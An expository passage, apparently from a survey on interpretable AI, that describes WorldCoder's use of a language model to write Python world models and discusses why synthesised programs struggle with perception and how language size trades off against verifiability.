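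*WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) uses a language model to write a world model. The agent explores a simple environment, writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do, and corrects the program when a prediction fails. In small grid worlds, it needed much less experience than deep reinforcement learning. A person can read the program, but the agent has checked it only against its own experience, so the program may be wrong about actions the agent hasn't tried.

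Programs fall short of trained networks mainly in perception. Nobody has found a short program that reliably recognises a cat from pixels. A synthesised program can call a neural network to process the image and then apply logical rules to the output, but a proof about the program is then only as trustworthy as the network.

Making the programs longer doesn't solve this. A trained network is itself a very long program that nobody can read. Programs in general are harder to verify than ReLU networks, because no algorithm can decide every question about a program with unrestricted loops. Synthesised programs are easy to verify because designers keep the language small, which also limits what the programs can do.
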